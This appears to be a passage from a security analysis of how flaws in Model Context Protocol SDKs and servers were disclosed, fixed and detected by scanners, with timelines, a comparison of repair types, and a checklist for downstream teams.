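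Maintainers can also overlook a second copy of a flaw in their own SDK. The December 2025 fix for Python covered the two HTTP transports. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026), published in July, describes the same missing check in a third transport, the already deprecated WebSocket. The SDK contained the protection, but nobody had connected it to this transport. Both flaws have a score of 7.6.

The table shows how long the main cases took:

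| Flaw | Earliest known report | Fix released | Advisory | SDKs affected | What users have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS rebinding | April 2025, for the MCP Inspector | By December 2, 2025 | December 2, 2025 | TypeScript, Python | Update; add the check to custom servers |
| DNS rebinding in other SDKs | December 2, 2025, through the first two advisories | By the date of each advisory | April 1 to May 6, 2026 | Go, Java, Rust | Update; in Java, also set up a validator |
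| Replies to the wrong client, 1.x | July 2025 | By February 4, 2026 | February 4, 2026 | TypeScript | Update; stop sharing objects between clients |
| Use of another client's session | March 2026 | By July 2026 | July 2026 | Python | Update; supply the user's identity if many users share one client ID |
| False login service | Early 2026 | September 7, 2026 | Later in September 2026 | Python | Update; clear old registrations; set `issuer=` for two providers |
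| Five flaws, including the wrong-client leak in 2.x | July 2025, for the 1.x form of the leak | October 2, 2026, for 2.x | October 20, 2026 | TypeScript | Update; for three flaws, also change code or settings |
| LangFlow's open access to commands | January 11, 2026 | Incomplete at first | October 28, 2026 | None; the flaw is in the product | Stop using 1.12.8 and earlier |

Maintainers may acknowledge a report long before they fix the flaw, as happened with LangFlow. Its maintainers took 66 days to acknowledge OX's report directly, and OX published before there was a complete fix. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) discusses a bulletin from IBM, LangFlow's owner, published on October 28, 290 days after OX's report. An outsider could still get an administrator's session without logging in. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the token, which doesn't help much if an attacker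 can request another one.

### Fixes that come before their advisories

The Python maintainers released the fix for the false login service on September 7 and published the advisory later that month. According to The Hacker News, the release notes already mentioned the new issuer checks. The TypeScript maintainers released version 2.3.0 on October 2, 18 days before their five advisories.

A quiet fix protects teams that update routinely before attackers receive a description of the flaw. After the advisory, attackers may need little skill. PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK* counts six public programs that demonstrate the first wrong-client leak. (The same page says the flaw was in production for about fifteen months, which can't be right, because MCP itself was only fourteen months old when the advisory came out.)

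When maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, attackers can still find it by comparing the old code with the new, while most downstream teams see only another version number. The TypeScript SDK has a new release about every five and a half days on average, according to releasealert.dev's *modelcontextprotocol/typescript-sdk*, so a team that reviews updates once a month has no reason to install any particular one sooner.

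How much the delay helps depends on the type of fix. Updating is enough to fix the TypeScript redirect flaw, so teams that updated early in October were safe before the advisory. But the check for tokens issued to another service stays off until a developer turns it on. Few developers would do that before they knew about the flaw, so during those 18 days attackers could study the change while almost nobody benefited from it. The same applied to nightly jobs that used the Python SDK, because they also needed the `issuer=` setting.

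Maintainers can reasonably wait a short time before they explain a fix that works automatically. When users have to do something themselves, the advisory should come out on the same day as the fix. By that standard, at least the three advisories that required users to make changes should have come out on October 2. The maintainers instead published all five together, which gave teams a single announcement to read, but that convenience doesn't seem to justify 18 days of exposure.

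Publishing a flaw before any fix exists is a harder choice. Billières published the Python login flaw, with a working demonstration, about half a year before the maintainers fixed it. Anthropic had not set a date until which the details had to stay secret. The article helped attackers, but it also told users about their only protection, which was to connect only to servers they trusted. A public proposal in the MCP project already discussed the underlying problem, so withholding the article would have kept less secret than usual.

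### Four kinds of repair

The MCP cases contain four kinds of repair, which divide the work between maintainers and downstream developers in different ways:

| Repair | Example | Cost to developers | Who remains unprotected after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer default | The Go SDK checks requests that arrive through localhost | Usually none, but some legitimate requests may fail | Servers with a setup that the default doesn't cover |
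| Refusal to run unsafe code | The TypeScript SDK rejects a server object shared between clients | The server may stop working until someone rewrites the code | Teams that go back to the old version |
| Opt-in fix | The TypeScript SDK can check whom a token is for | No disruption, but someone has to read the advisory and change the code | Everyone who doesn't turn it on |
| Warning in documentation | Anthropic's advice to use stdio adapters with caution | Time to find and read it, then to write a protection | Everyone who doesn't act on it |

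A safer default is the best fix if the SDK can recognise an attack without the developer's help. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), also calls for implementations to enforce secure behaviour by default.

A refusal is suitable when the code is unsafe for nearly everyone who runs it. It causes developers the most trouble when they update, which can surprise them if they install what looks like a minor version. But they also learn exactly which servers have the problem.

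Some fixes have to be opt-in because only the developer has the missing information, as with the Python SDK's `issuer=` setting. Maintainers may also make a fix opt-in to avoid breaking existing software, as with the TypeScript limit on array elements, though a high default limit would have caused very little disruption.

Maintainers can introduce a fix as an option and make it compulsory later. In the Python SDK, `issuer=` is optional until version 3.0, which will reject code that omits it. This gives developers time to prepare.

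Warnings are the weakest fix because they don't change the software. They can still help people who are about to write new code, as the corrected README examples for the TypeScript SDK do.

### Why a scanner can call an unfinished repair complete

A dependency scanner compares the library versions in a project with a database of known flaws. For the token flaw in the TypeScript SDK, the part of a record that the scanner uses looks roughly like this:

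```json
{"package": "@modelcontextprotocol/server",
 "introduced": "2.0.0", "fixed": "2.3.0"}
```

The scanner raises an alert if the project contains version 2.2.0, and the alert disappears after an update to 2.3.0. The record has no field for `expectedResource`, the setting that turns the new check on, so the scanner can't detect that the server still accepts tokens meant for another service if the setting is off. A tool would have to analyse the developer's own code to detect this.

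The instruction missing from an alert is often in the full advisory. CIRCL's *GHSA-w48q-cv73-mx4w* (2025) reproduces the TypeScript advisory on DNS rebinding, which lists two steps for developers with a custom Express setup, updating and adding `hostHeaderValidation()`. GitLab's short solution for the same flaw includes only the update. A developer with a custom Express setup who reads only the alert would therefore update without adding the validation.

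Scanners can also report a flaw that has been fixed. If developers close the wrong-client leak in their own code but keep the old SDK, the scanner still reports the project as vulnerable because the SDK's version number hasn't changed.

Some flaws don't trigger an alert. Like the Python login flaw, two new advisories for Laravel's AI and MCP packages had no CVE number in late September, and Barnes warned that scanners relying on those numbers might miss them. Databases can also be late to list a flaw. According to OSV, the Python community's advisory database added its record for DNS rebinding on July 7, 2026, 217 days after the original advisory. Most scanners combine several databases, but one that used only this database would have missed the flaw until then.

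Archived reference servers are even harder to detect. The flaws Glow Labs found in them have no CVE numbers, and a coding agent often starts these servers through `npx` without adding them to a dependency file. Zorz explains that security software on the machine detects only a trusted program installing a public package.

### How long the delays last

The best available measurements cover MCP servers, not the SDKs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* tracks 53 server vulnerabilities from their first public report. Developers fixed 41 of them, taking 37.3 days on average. The other 12 were still open when the study ended, an average of 92.3 days after they were reported.

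Four of the 41 repairs (9.8%) did not work. In the Markdownify server, a developer responded to a request-forgery report by blocking private addresses. A user then pointed out that attackers could bypass the check in the same ways as in the project the check came from.

These repairs changed an average of 203.6 lines of code across 5.5 functions. By comparison, the TypeScript SDK's slow regular expression needed two extra commas. The average repair time combines cases that are measured differently. The whole repair counts if someone posts the flaw in a public issue, but if a maintainer fixes a privately reported flaw before announcing it, the public delay is zero, however long the private work took.

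None of these figures includes the time users take to install the fix. In one example of this delay involving the SDKs, GitLab published its advisory for the mcp-handler package 56 days after the SDK's own advisory on replies to the wrong client. The package listed the SDK as a *peer dependency*, which means that mcp-handler specifies which SDK versions it accepts, but the project using it installs the SDK. Since mcp-handler accepted old versions, projects could keep the flaw without a warning from the package manager. The 56 days are only the time between the two advisories. Some projects had probably installed the new SDK earlier, and others may still not have.

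### What a downstream team should do

Each of these steps would have helped in at least one real case:

1. List every copy of the SDK, including those that come with other libraries. For TypeScript, KIberblick recommends the command `npm ls` with the names of the three MCP packages. This would have revealed an old SDK in a project that used mcp-handler.
2. List the MCP servers separately, from the configuration files of each host and from the programs running on developers' machines. Replace any that their maintainers have archived, such as the browser server in which Glow Labs found a flaw.
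3. Subscribe to the advisories of each SDK's repository. A team that waited for a CVE number would have missed the Python login flaw in September.
4. Read the whole advisory before closing an alert, and search the code for each setting it names. After the TypeScript update of October 2026, these are `expectedResource` and `maxToolInputElements`. For the Python login fix, it is `issuer=`.
5. Look for code copied from official examples, such as the shared server object in the old fastify README.
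6. Before installing an update in production, test it with at least two clients whose requests overlap. Some servers that share objects fail on version 2.3.0 of the TypeScript SDK only under this condition. If the server fails, change the code and don't go back to the old version.
7. Try the attack after the repair. For DNS rebinding, send a local server a request with a foreign name in the `Host` header and confirm that the server refuses it. Use a simple web client for this, because an SDK's own client may block a malformed request before it leaves.
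8. Check that the application supplies the information the fix needs. If many users share one client ID, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-52869* advises developers to include each user's identity in the Python SDK's token data.
9. Replace any secrets that an attacker may already have obtained through a false login service or a redirect, because updating the client stops only new leaks.
10. Limit what an attacker can reach if a fix turns out to be incomplete. Teams that kept LangFlow off the public internet and ran it with few permissions were much safer during the 290 days between OX's report and IBM's bulletin.
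11. If other projects depend on the team's own package, raise the minimum SDK version and publish an advisory, as the mcp-handler case required. Its users may not know that they have the SDK at all.
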